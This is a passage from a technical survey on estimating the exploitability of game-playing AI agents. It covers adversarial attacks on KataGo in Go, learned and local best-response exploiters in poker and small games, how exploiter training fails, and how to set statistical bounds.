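With only 50 games, a 95 percent confidence interval for the last figure runs from about 58 to 84 percent. The whole range is above one half, so the lower bound on exploitability is very likely still positive at ten million visits. A search of that size takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. To finish the games in reasonable time, the researchers split KataGo's search over 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken its play for a given number of visits.

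Tree search helps only slowly because it evaluates positions with the same network. It can correct the mistake about the ring only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, because every shorter line ends in a position that the network still rates as good for KataGo.

The win rate could fall even if search didn't improve KataGo's judgement, because the exploiter's search-free model of KataGo gets less accurate as KataGo searches more, and KataGo might also build fewer rings. Pelrine therefore tested KataGo on the last winnable position from each of ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits. KataGo found a winning move in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. So search helps KataGo to recognise the danger, although the sample is small and Pelrine had picked positions with clear right and wrong moves.

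These ten games came from an older version of the exploiter, which had trained against at most 256 visits. Over 25 wins, its traps closed an average of about 6.4 moves before the capture, compared with 8.4 moves over 25 wins by the finished version against ten million visits. A few extra moves make a trap much harder to find, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move. The finished exploiter had probably learned to set deeper traps during its extra training. Selection may also explain part of the difference, since shallow traps would have failed against ten million visits and so not appeared among the wins.

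Practical amounts of search may not be enough to avoid the deepest traps. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and let it search with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the exploiter did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and going beyond 600 may have hurt. It won while looking at far fewer positions than KataGo, so it can't have won by calculating further ahead, and most of what it needed was already in its network.

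### KataGo's robustness since the attack

KataGo's training run began to include cyclic positions in December 2022, which stopped the original exploiter. But exploiters with further training beat the newer networks, including the strongest one from December 2023. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that this network was vulnerable both to a modified cyclic attack and to a different attack without rings.

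Researchers have also tested whether a different kind of network would remove the blind spot. The earlier vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from nearby points. Transformers can connect distant parts of the board directly, which might help them recognise a ring. The team behind the original attack trained a transformer-based Go agent, which they estimated to be just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that this agent was still vulnerable to the original cyclic attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining the two designs defended better against the cyclic-adversary than a purely convolutional network with ten blocks. This is evidence of improvement against one existing exploiter, which had not trained against the new network.

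These findings matter more now that KataGo is changing design. KataGo's training site announced a very strong new convolutional network in April 2026, and the project has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, credits the transformer design with "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in its announcement *Transformers are here*, but gives no results against an exploiter.

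KataGo's published ratings can't fill this gap because they come entirely from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that none of these networks can exploit. The training site also warns that rating networks this way may inflate the ratings slightly. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still lists circular groups among the things that Go programs struggle with.

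## Checking learned exploiters against exact answers in small games

Nobody knows how close the Go exploiters came to a best response against KataGo, because nobody can compute one. But researchers can run an exploiter in a game small enough for the exact calculation and measure how much of the possible winnings it finds. The usual score is

fraction recovered = approximate NashConv / NashConv

The half-trained rock-paper-scissors exploiter from earlier averages 0.1 points per game when 0.3 are available, so it recovers a third. A recovered share clearly above 100 percent suggests an error, such as an exploiter that can see the agent's cards.

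### What ISMCTS-BR recovered

*Approximate Exploitability* applies this test to ISMCTS-BR in poker and in small versions of two other games, Goofspiel and Scotland Yard. In Goofspiel, each player holds the same numbered cards and secretly bids one for each prize, which goes to the higher bid. In Scotland Yard, detectives chase a mostly hidden player around a map. The researchers drew four maps small enough for exact calculation.

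One opponent picks a legal move uniformly at random. The other plays a policy from CFR+, an equilibrium-finding algorithm, stopped after ten iterations so that the policy is still exploitable.

| Game | Against random play | Against CFR+ after 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 99.9% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 95.7% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, Glasses | 99% | 94.9% |
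| Scotland Yard, War Museum | 96% | 99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, Queen Mary's Garden | 98% | 99.6% |
| Scotland Yard, Kennington Double | 99% | 97.6% |

The CFR+ results are more informative. A random player behaves the same way in every situation, while a CFR+ policy depends on the player's cards and on what has happened so far, so the exploiter has to find different weaknesses in different places. The paper reports that ISMCTS-BR also came close to the exact value when CFR+ ran for longer, but the percentages become unstable as NashConv shrinks. An exploiter that falls 0.01 short of the exact value scores 99 percent when NashConv is 1, but only 50 percent when it is 0.02.

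The poker tests mostly used very simple policies that ignore their cards:

| Game | Always folds | Always raises | Calls or raises, half each | Always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Limit Texas hold'em | 100% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| No-limit Texas hold'em | 100% | 77% | 95% | 99% |

In the no-limit game, the exploiter could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all in.

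Not all of these percentages have an exact value underneath. The limit figures rest on Johanson and colleagues' calculations, but for no-limit Timbers and colleagues borrowed an estimate from Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, the paper that introduced local best response. Each player there has 200 big blinds. The best reply to a player who always calls is to wait until all the cards are out, then go all in whenever the chance of winning is above one half. This happens in half of all hands, and the exploiter wins three quarters of those bets, so it earns

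½ · (¾ − ¼) · 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

Timbers and colleagues also used 50 as the ceiling for the two policies that raise. Those policies never fold either, so a best response can't win more than about 50 from them. It may win less, because raises force it to put chips in before it has seen all the cards. The 77 percent is therefore probably an underestimate. Some of the shortfall is probably real, though, because always-raise also gave the worst result in limit hold'em, where the ceiling is exact.

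The paper also lists 100 percent in Go and 99 percent on the full Scotland Yard map, both against random play. For these figures, it assumes that a best response would win every game, which is hardly in doubt. But any competent Go program beats a random player, so we can't infer from the result how well ISMCTS-BR exploits a strong one.

A high percentage can still leave a large absolute error. In limit hold'em, the exploiter won 7,960 of the 8,800 mbb/h that a random player can lose, or 90 percent, summed over the two seats. The shortfall averages 420 mbb/h per seat. The five leading programs in the 2010 poker competition had exploitabilities of 135 to 399 mbb/h, so an error of 420 against any of them would have hidden its exploitability completely.

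The scores also depend on how the exploiter was trained. Against always-call in limit hold'em, the preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* reports 69 percent and the conference version reports 97 percent. Against random play, the preprint reports 98.9 percent and the conference version 90 percent. The preprint also compares an exploiter that stores its values in a table with one that uses a neural network. Against random play in Leduc, the table recovered 99.6 percent and the network 85.9 percent, so nearly all of the loss in that experiment came from the network's approximation rather than the search.

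### When the simpler method wins

Local best response, which needs no training, is a useful comparison for ISMCTS-BR. In limit hold'em, a player who always calls can lose at most 2,330 mbb/h over the two seats. Local best response won 2,310 of this and ISMCTS-BR won 2,270. Local best response assumes checking and calling, which is correct here, while ISMCTS-BR had to learn how this opponent plays. Against random play the assumption is wrong, and local best response won 5,690 mbb/h, compared with 7,960 for ISMCTS-BR.

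A second weakness of local best response is that it is greedy. Suppose it has a 55 percent chance of winning the hand, and the remaining cards are equally likely to change this to 90 percent or 20 percent. Going all in now with 200 big blinds earns an average of 200 · (0.55 − 0.45) = 20 big blinds. Waiting, and going all in only if the good cards arrive, earns an average of ½ · 200 · (0.9 − 0.1) = 80, ignoring the few chips already in the pot. Local best response bets at once because it doesn't evaluate the option of waiting for information.

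Lisý and Bowling found that local best response won 34 big blinds per hand from always-call in the no-limit game when it could bet from the start. When they made it check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 49, almost the full 50. ISMCTS-BR won 49.7 without that restriction. Against the policy that mixes calls and raises, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9, while local best response's best result was 24.4.

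On this evidence ISMCTS-BR looks like the better exploiter, but the results against Slumbot are less favourable:

| Exploiter | Actions it could use | Rounds in which it could bet | Winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISMCTS-BR | Fold, call, pot, all in | All | 1,259 |
| Local best response | Fold, call | None | 522 |
| Local best response | Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | All | 763 |
| Local best response | Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Last two | 3,763 |
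| Local best response | Fold, call, pot, all in | Last two | 4,020 |

ISMCTS-BR beat every version of local best response that was not told to wait, and lost to both versions that were. The instruction to wait came from human knowledge of poker. Lisý and Bowling explain that large early bets are costly because they commit chips before the later cards are known and make the opponent fold before it has put much money in the pot.

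ISMCTS-BR could also have waited to bet, and it had all four of the actions that local best response used to win 4,020 mbb/h. A policy worth about that much was therefore available to it, but its training found one worth 31 percent as much. The two exploiters did not play exactly the same program, because ISMCTS-BR played a reconstruction of the 2016 Slumbot that Timbers and colleagues made with data files and advice from Slumbot's author. The reconstruction would have to be far less exploitable than the original to explain the gap.

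The Slumbot result also shows why nobody should use a small-game score as a correction factor. If ISMCTS-BR typically recovers 95 percent of the exact value in small games, dividing its 1,259 mbb/h against Slumbot by 0.95 gives an estimated exploitability of about 1,325 mbb/h, but local best response had already won three times that much from the original program.

### Equal exploitability, different difficulty

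Timbers and colleagues compared two Leduc policies that are almost equally exploitable: always-fold, and CFR+ stopped after seven iterations. ISMCTS-BR took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ policy because that policy's mistakes depend on the cards and the betting, so the exploiter has to learn many separate replies. An agent that always folds loses its one-chip ante every hand, and the exploiter only has to learn to keep betting.

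When a learning curve rises slowly in a large game, the agent may be only slightly exploitable, or it may be highly exploitable in ways that take a long time to discover. Researchers who stopped both Leduc runs early would have reported a lower figure for the CFR+ policy and might have concluded that it was less exploitable, a conclusion that only the exact values rule out.

### Newer yardsticks

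Most exact tests still use tiny games. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) provides fast implementations of ten games with hidden information, but measures exploitability only in Leduc and Kuhn poker and scores the other eight by chips won or win rate. Small games do at least let researchers check the results of different programs against each other. *BluffJAX* reports that a random player in Leduc has an exploitability of 2.3736 chips per hand, which agrees with the 2.37 that follows from the preprint of *Approximate Exploitability*.

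*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* extends exact calculation to five much larger games. One is a version of Liar's Dice in which each player rolls two five-sided dice. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex, a connection game, in which the opponent's moves are hidden. Each is played under two sets of rules: a player who tries to use an occupied cell chooses again under one and loses the turn under the other. The five games have between 6 million and 27 million information states, roughly 6,400 to 29,000 times as many as Leduc. The library still computes exact exploitability in about 30 to 90 seconds, partly by splitting the work on the board games across the 81 possible pairs of opening moves.

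These games would make good tests for learned exploiters, but researchers have used them mainly to evaluate agents. *NashDreamer*, for example, reports exact NashConv for hidden-move tic-tac-toe, Leduc and five-card Goofspiel. For 13-card Goofspiel and a 5×5 version of Battleships, it trains ten PPO exploiters per seat and keeps the best result from each seat. It warns against comparing the two kinds of figure. Running the same PPO exploiters on hidden-move tic-tac-toe would show how much exploitability they miss in that game.

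*NashDreamer* includes a check that needs no exact answer. If an exploiter wins less from the frozen agent than a copy of the agent would, its training has fallen short. The check catches only severe failures, since an exploiter can do better than a copy and still be far from a best response.

Another approach is to calibrate the exploiter on smaller versions of the target game. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) does this for takeover auctions, in which two companies bid for a third whose true value neither knows. Each bidder receives noisy signals about the value, and every extra signal multiplies the number of situations it has to plan for. Naboulsi compared a learned best response with exact exploitability in auctions small enough to solve, then used it in one that was too large to solve. In the larger auction, the best agents reduced measured exploitability to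 the smallest amount the method could resolve, which Naboulsi reports only as a lower bound.

The small auctions have the same rules as the large one, so they are a more relevant test than an unrelated card game. The task is also unusually easy for an exploiter, because each bidder acts only once, so there are no long plans to discover.

Exact ceilings are useful even for agents that do not train against one fixed opponent. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that uses earlier hands to infer how its opponent plays. They tested it in Leduc against eight hand-written policies from its training and twelve new ones, and calculated the most any player could win from each. The agent seems to do slightly better against new opponents, averaging 1.16 big blinds per hand against them and 1.10 against the familiar ones.

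Dividing by the ceilings reverses this. The familiar opponents can lose 1.53 per hand on average and the new ones 1.92, so the agent took about 72 percent of the available winnings from the first group and 60 percent from the second. Even 60 percent is respectable for an agent that must identify its opponent while playing. Murgoci and colleagues exclude one opponent from their own fractions, a near-equilibrium Kuhn poker policy that can lose only 0.001 chips per hand. With so little to win, its fraction would mostly measure noise.

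Solvers provide another kind of exact answer in games without hidden information. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents for Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with perfect play. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

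The standard agents played 60 games of self-play in each setting and made at least one mistake in every game. In Connect Four, 78.5 percent of their moves matched the solver's choice. The solver prefers faster wins, so some of the mismatches may be slower wins. In Chomp, every mismatch in a winning position lets a perfect opponent win. The agents matched the solver on 60.9 percent of moves on a 9×10 board and 47.4 percent on a 10×11 board, and their first move was wrong in every game.

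This settles the Chomp agents' exploitability without training an exploiter. The first player wins with perfect play, so a perfect opponent beats the agent when the opponent moves first. When the agent moves first, its opening move is a losing one. If the agent always plays as it did in those 60 games, its exploitability is 1, the maximum. A learned exploiter should therefore win every game from either seat, and any losses would measure how far it falls short of a best response.

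### Why accuracy may not carry over to large games

A good score in a small game is evidence that the method works as intended. An exploiter that recovers 99 percent against a CFR+ policy is probably sampling the hidden cards and reading the rewards correctly, and learning from those rewards. Timbers and colleagues say tests against simple poker policies were particularly helpful while developing ISMCTS-BR. If an exploiter failed such a test, its low winnings against a strong agent would be very weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit.

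ISMCTS-BR trains on about 205 million positions (100,000 batches of 2,048). Spread evenly over Leduc's 936 information states, that is nearly 220,000 examples of each. In the largest of the five newer benchmark games it would be seven or eight, and in limit hold'em less than one for every million information states. An exploiter can therefore do well in Leduc by learning the right action for each situation separately, but in the larger games it must choose well in situations it has never seen. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* makes the same objection to judging agents by their results in Leduc.

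Limit hold'em is enormous, yet ISMCTS-BR recovered 89 to 100 percent against the simple policies there, so size is not the only obstacle. Those policies play the same way whatever their cards, so what an exploiter learns in one situation applies almost everywhere. A strong agent's mistakes may occur only with certain cards after certain bets, and the gains from exploiting them may cancel out if the exploiter gets those conditions slightly wrong.

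Local best response recovered 99 percent of the exact value against always-call in limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling also ran it against a much stronger no-limit program that distinguished every possible hand, with play restricted to folding, calling, betting the pot and going all in. Local best response lost 536 mbb/h under these restrictions, while an exact best response won 90 mbb/h.

In Chomp, a small change to the board can make a trained agent fail. Kong and colleagues found that on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the standard agent matched the solver on every winning turn of the games they examined. Adding one column to either board made it fail on the first move. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirroring the opponent's moves, but no such simple plan is known for rectangular boards. Kong and colleagues tested an agent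 rather than an exploiter, but ISMCTS-BR trains its network in much the same way.

A more demanding test would use a strong agent in a large game, where the agent's exact exploitability is known. The limit hold'em competition programs whose exploitability Johanson and colleagues calculated would qualify, but the published ISMCTS-BR results for that game cover only random play and the policies that ignore their cards.

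## How exploiter training fails and hides weaknesses

An exploiter's final win rate may be low because the agent is hard to exploit or because the exploiter's training failed, and the win rate alone does not show which. Training can fail in several ways, and each needs a different fix.

### When the exploiter never wins

In the preprint of *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style chess agent, saved copies of it during training, and ran their exploiter against several of them. The exploiter learned to beat the copy from 50,000 training steps, but not the copies from 100,000 steps or later.

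The finished agent was not a strong player. Its network alone could not beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, at the lowest setting. With search, the agent beat level 5 but no higher level. Stockfish at full strength would almost certainly have given a better lower bound than the exploiter did, so the agent had many weaknesses for an exploiter to find.

The preprint attributes the failure to a missing learning signal. Suppose a loss has a payoff of −1 and the exploiter loses every game. Its value network correctly learns to predict −1 in every position. All moves then have the same estimated value, so the PUCT rule spreads the search's visits roughly in proportion to the network's existing move probabilities. Training the network to imitate those visits changes almost nothing. PPO gets stuck in the same way, because the advantage of every action is the payoff minus the critic's estimate,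 −1 − (−1) = 0.

Rare wins help only a little. If the exploiter wins a fraction p of its games and there are no draws, the variance of the payoff is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when the players are evenly matched and about 0.04 when the exploiter wins one game in a hundred. An exploiter that wins one game in 10,000 on average has a 37 percent chance of winning none of its first 10,000 games.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The exploiter drew about 10 percent of its chess games against an opponent that moved at random, so it may simply have been bad at finishing games. The researchers did not tune its settings for chess because each run was expensive.

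One remedy is a curriculum, which gives the exploiter opponents it can sometimes beat. This greatly raised win rates in Go. In chess, the exploiter that had beaten the 50,000-step copy would have been a natural starting point against the next copy. The conference version of *Approximate Exploitability* introduced a curriculum but reports results for it only in Go. It also helps to add training targets that the network can learn from even in lost games, like those in KataGo's training program.

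Extra rewards can also help train attackers. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to write reward functions for attackers in simulated contests such as humanoid sumo. In each round, GPT-4o writes four candidates, and the researchers train a separate attacker on each. The sumo reward favours stability early in training and aggression once the attacker wins more often. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, gives its attacker a separate reward for making the robot fail, because attackers trained only on a zero-sum reward may stop improving.

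Such rewards can guide an exploiter's training but can also misdirect it. For example, a sumo attacker rewarded for approaching its opponent may learn to approach without ever winning.

### Good actions that the exploiter never tries

Some exploiters win often enough to learn but never try the actions that would earn the most. In the Diplomacy position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, random sampling finds a decisive action about once in a million tries. DORA considers 1,000 new actions at a time during training and 10,000 when it plays, so if it chose them at random, they would include a decisive action about 0.1 percent and 1 percent of the time, respectively. Using a network to propose actions doesn't solve this problem if the network also gives the decisive action a tiny probability, because training reinforces only actions that the program has tried.

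DORA instead takes one of the best actions found so far, picks a random place on the map, and gives new random orders to the player's units next to it. Suppose changing the orders of two neighbouring units would turn a good action into a decisive one. Each unit has 26 legal orders, so there are 676 combinations. If only one of the map's 75 locations selects exactly those two units, each try has a 1 in 50,700 chance of finding the change. With 10,000 tries, all starting from the right action, the chance of finding it at least once would be about 18 percent.

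In tests of agents for the two-player game, this method produced a final Elo rating of 1023, compared with 956 with random sampling and 927 with no search for new actions (standard error of 13 points each). The strongest exploiter against DORA also used this method.

Bakhtin and colleagues also found that an untrained network guides exploration poorly. It may happen to strongly favour a few actions, and the program then needs a lot of training to rediscover the others. They began DORA's training with actions drawn uniformly at random, which taught the network to propose a wide range of actions before it started to specialise.

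Researchers can also make the search space smaller. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of agents for the strategy game StarCraft II, introduced new exploiters that explore a smaller space, train for longer, or balance the two. A smaller space is easier to learn, but it may leave out a winning strategy.

### More options, lower winnings

Extra actions can't reduce a best response's winnings, but they can reduce an actual exploiter's. Lisý and Bowling ran local best response against several no-limit poker programs while varying the actions it could use and the rounds in which it could bet. Its winnings, in mbb/h, include:

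| Actions available | Rounds with choices | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Act1 | Program with full card information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All | 1,048 | 721 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Fold, call, pot, all in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

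Against Hyperborean 2013, adding 56 bet sizes cut the winnings from 1,048 to 619. The cause lies in how local best response values a bet. When there is nothing to call, its estimate for a bet of size a into a pot of size P is

f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a]

Here f is the probability that the opponent folds, and w is the probability of winning if the opponent doesn't fold. The formula assumes that nobody bets again.

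Suppose the pot holds 2 big blinds and local best response has a 90 percent chance of winning. It values a check at 0.9 · 2 = 1.8. A bet of 20 makes the opponent fold 95 percent of the time, and w is 0.6 against the hands that remain. The estimate for the bet is then

0.95 · 2 + 0.05 · (0.6 · 22 − 0.4 · 20) = 2.16

so it bets. But suppose that after a check this opponent would have bet 5 big blinds in a later round. Checking and then calling would have earned 0.9 · 7 − 0.1 · 5 = 5.8. A version of local best response that can't bet checks and collects the 5.8, while the version with more options drives the opponent out for about 2.2.

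The conference version of *Approximate Exploitability* quotes two ranges to show how sensitive the method is. The first is 496 to 3,763 mbb/h, for Slumbot. The second is −867 to 46, from *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020), which trained a poker agent called ARMAC. That paper gives the winnings in chips, but the conference version gives the same numbers in mbb/h. With the usual big blind of 100 chips, 46 chips would be 460 mbb/h.

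Local best response won 46 chips per hand from ARMAC when it could only fold or call. It lost 519 per hand when it could also bet the pot or go all in, and 867 when it could make those bets only from the third round on. Waiting until the third round had greatly improved its results against Slumbot, so no single restriction works best against every agent.

The ARMAC results also show that a poor choice of actions can completely hide a weakness. Before training, the agent lost 704 chips per hand to the version that could bet in every round. After one hour of training, it beat that version by 561 chips per hand. A researcher who used only this test would have found nothing to exploit from then on, but the version that could only fold or call was still winning after 18 days of training.

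Because every version is a legal opponent, a researcher can run several and report the highest bound. At least one version should use actions that the agent did not train on. The last program in the table has a strategy only for folding, calling, betting the pot and going all in, so it has to treat any other bet as one of these.

An exact best response restricted to this program's own four actions wins only 90 mbb/h from it. Local best response won 2,403 mbb/h with its 56 bet sizes, and 1,849 mbb/h with just a minimum bet, three multiples of the pot, and all in. An exploiter restricted to the program's four actions could not have found this weakness by training longer.

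### Errors in the opponent model and the network

An exploiter that searches can also fail because it predicts the agent's replies badly, as the Go exploiters did when they missed winning captures. A better model of the agent helps, but some agents are hard to predict because they make random choices that outsiders can't see.

Lisý and Bowling gave the program with full card information a random rule for translating unfamiliar bets, so a single query revealed only one of the strategies it might use. They averaged ten queries to estimate the program's probabilities, and drew the move it played from a new query so that the bound stayed valid. Local best response won 1,981 mbb/h against the random rule, compared with 2,403 against the fixed rule. Some of the drop is probably because the random rule is harder to exploit, so it is unclear how much the estimation error reduced the winnings.

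An exploiter could learn to predict what happens after each of its own actions instead of querying the agent. *NashDreamer* warns that a model that isn't given the opponent's actions confuses the rules of the game with the opponent's habits. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where payoffs double whenever someone plays paper, a model given both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the error of a model given only one player's actions grew during training. This confusion may not harm an exploiter trained against one frozen agent, but the model will be out of date as soon as a curriculum moves on to a different agent.

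The exploiter's network can introduce errors even when its opponent model is perfect. Networks tend to treat similar situations alike, so they can miss a weakness that depends on a small detail. For example, a bluff might gain 1 chip in one of five equally likely situations and lose 0.5 in each of the other four, while the alternative is worth 0. A network that can't tell the five situations apart never bluffs, because bluffing in all of them loses 0.2 chips per hand on average. A best response bluffs only in the one good situation and earns 0.2 chips per hand on average.

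Comparing the network with a table in a small game measures this error, which was large in Leduc poker. The preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* reports a smaller gap in Liar's Dice with one die each, where the network recovered 94.2 percent of the available winnings against random play and the table recovered 97.4 percent. A bigger network, more training data, or an input that makes the relevant detail explicit may close a large gap.

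### Settling on the first exploit

Reinforcement learning repeats what has worked, so an exploiter may stop exploring once it has found one profitable plan. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* illustrates this with a grid in which a reward of 1 lies near the starting square and a reward of 2 lies further away. The game ends when the learner reaches either one. Most learners find the nearer reward first, quickly learn to walk straight to it, and then rarely get far enough to find the larger one.

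How quickly this happens depends on how much the exploiter still explores. Suppose a better plan needs three particular moves in a row, with ten legal moves each time. An exploiter that plays at random makes all three once in 1,000 attempts. Once it has settled on another plan and plays a random move only 2 percent of the time, it makes each needed move with probability 0.002, and all three about 8 times in a billion attempts, which is 125,000 times less often.

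To avoid settling on the first reward it finds, ARMAC keeps playing its old policies alongside the current one. Some of them date from before it found that reward and still explore enough to find the second. Researchers can also restart the exploiter from scratch, or block the first exploit and train again. In Go, blocking the pass-adversary's exploit led to the much stronger cyclic attack.

In games that are not zero-sum, an exploiter has an even easier first exploit, which is to sabotage its own play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested frozen agents in a game where two players earn rewards by collecting coins together. An attacker trained only to reduce the agent's reward learned to collect nothing, so every agent scored zero regardless of its weaknesses. The paper's training method found a more informative attack, which held one agent to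 a reward of 4.6, compared with the 240 it earned with a copy of itself. This problem does not arise in zero-sum games, where an exploiter cannot gain by sabotaging its own play.

### Choosing the exploiter's starting weights

Starting from a competent network gives the exploiter some wins to learn from immediately. *Learning to Beat ByteRL* (2024) measured the benefit in a collectible card game, with ByteRL as the frozen agent and five runs per setting. In three of the settings, exploiters with random starting weights took more than twice as long to reach a 75 percent win rate as pre-trained ones. The pre-trained exploiters learned to beat ByteRL on sets of up to 512 decks and matched it on 1,024 decks during training.

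If the frozen agent's weights are available, an exploiter can start from them. It is then as strong as the agent from the outset, but it also has the agent's blind spots. During a cyclic attack, KataGo's network would predict a loss for the exploiter until just before it captured the ring, so the exploiter's search would avoid the positions leading up to the capture. The network could learn to evaluate them correctly only from games in which the exploiter carried out the attack anyway.

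Some evidence suggests this danger is not always serious. The strongest exploiter against DORA started from DORA's own networks and still won most of its games. Nobody ran the same exploiter from random weights, so it is unclear whether copying the weights helped or hurt. DORA's weakness may also have been easy for its value network to learn to recognise.

The chess preprint's proposed fix carries the same risk. Instead of starting from a random network, the exploiter would start from one trained to predict the results of the agent's self-play games. It would therefore learn to evaluate positions from games played by the agent it is meant to exploit.

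Copied weights may also learn slowly because training for too long has reduced the network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning from new data. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on a fixed set of recorded data and then let them learn from new experience. Longer training on the recorded data hardly changed their performance, but it steadily lowered FAU, a measure of how much of the network is still active. Policies that had trained on the recorded data for one or two million steps improved little from new experience.

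Exploration may affect plasticity too. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) examined PPO in tasks such as robot control, where the policy draws each action from a bell curve. The width of the curve sets how much the policy explores, and the paper found that this width influences the loss of plasticity. If this carries over to board and card games, an exploiter that explores too little could miss good actions and also lose some of its ability to learn.

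Neither study trained exploiters, so we don't know how much the problem affects them. But a strong agent's network has usually been trained for a very long time, and a long curriculum adds more training. An earlier copy of the agent might be a better starting point, since it can already play the game but may have kept more plasticity. Where game records exist, another option is a network trained to imitate human players, which is less likely to share weaknesses that came from self-play.

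### Checking for failed training

The simplest check is to train several exploiters with different random seeds and keep the best. If each run has a 20 percent chance of finding an exploit, three runs find it at least once 49 percent of the time, and ten runs 89 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, ten runs all miss it 90 percent of the time. Repeating a run doesn't help if the same failure affects every run. The chess researchers ran their exploiter three more times, and it failed in much the same way each time.

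Exploiters trained with different learning methods are less likely to all fail in the same way. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for games with thousands of agents, searches for a best response with three learners and reports the highest result. The learners use PPO, REINFORCE (an older policy-gradient method) and a greedy method. On two tasks, the PPO and greedy learners reached at least 97 percent of the REINFORCE result, and on a third at least 94 percent. This agreement is reassuring, but all three could still have missed the same weakness.

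The paper also checks that the learning curves have flattened, with less than 1 percent change over the last 50 training iterations. A rising curve shows that the exploiter has more to learn, but a flat one is harder to interpret because an exploiter that never wins also has a flat curve. Even a long flat stretch can end late in training, as the cyclic-adversary's did against KataGo with search. When the curve is flat near zero, the researcher should check how many training games the exploiter has won.

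A positive control tests whether the exploiter can find a known weakness. Naboulsi built such controls for takeover auctions by mixing an equilibrium policy with uniformly random bidding. The results showed how small a weakness the learned best response could detect.

The same idea works in any game where the researcher can alter the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays its equilibrium policy 90 percent of the time and rock otherwise has an exploitability of 0.1, and an exploiter should learn to play paper. In Go, a researcher could make the agent ignore threats in one corner of the board. The planted flaw should be about as hard to find as the flaws that matter. The 50,000-step chess copy was in effect a positive control. The exploiter passed, which made a simple programming error unlikely but did not show that the exploiter could beat a slightly better player.

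In a small game, an exact equilibrium policy is also a useful test opponent, because an exploiter that consistently wins more than the game value against it must have access to hidden information. Naboulsi's software guards against such leaks by building each bidder's view of the game only from its own signals and public information.

Researchers can also test each exploiter against agents it did not train on. Suppose agent A's own exploiter wins 0.1 points per game from it, but an exploiter trained against agent B wins 0.25 from A. A's own exploiter has then missed a better strategy, and the lower bound on A's exploitability rises to 0.25. The second exploiter would also make a good starting point for a new training run against A. If it had won nothing from A, that would have been little evidence that A is hard to exploit, since an exploit may depend on behavior specific to B.

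Comparing weak and strong exploiters can show whether an agent's apparent robustness depends on the exploiter used to test it. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) made this comparison in the seven-player game. Its "few-shot" exploiter draws a small number of samples from the agent's policy and looks for a good reply to them. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning did better against this exploiter than one trained to imitate human games, but their advantage was less clear against the best exploiter found for each agent.

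## Estimating an exploiter's winnings from a limited number of games

The average winnings measured in an exploiter's test games differ from what a best response would earn by the sum of two gaps:

best response's winnings − measured average = (best response's winnings − exploiter's expected winnings) + (exploiter's expected winnings − measured average)

An exploiter's expected winnings are the average it would win per game over an unlimited number of games. The opponent's exploitability is at least as large as these expected winnings, and only a better exploiter can narrow the gap. The average over n games also differs from the expected winnings because of luck, which can push it in either direction. This difference typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

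If the exploiter was lucky, its average winnings may be higher than the agent's true exploitability, so the average alone is not a valid lower bound. A valid claim uses the lower end of a confidence interval instead. When only the lower end matters, a one-sided 95 percent interval starts 1.645 standard errors below the average, and intervals computed this way contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated tests. The exploiter trained against the Liar's Poker agent Solly won 12 dollars per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3 dollars, so the lower end is 12 − 1.645 · 3, or about 7 dollars. For approximate NashConv, the standard error is √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors for the two seats.

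### Intervals for win rates

The Clopper-Pearson interval is the usual cautious choice for counts of wins. If the exploiter wins k of n independent games, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is the win rate p at which k or more wins would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

Σ from i = k to n of C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

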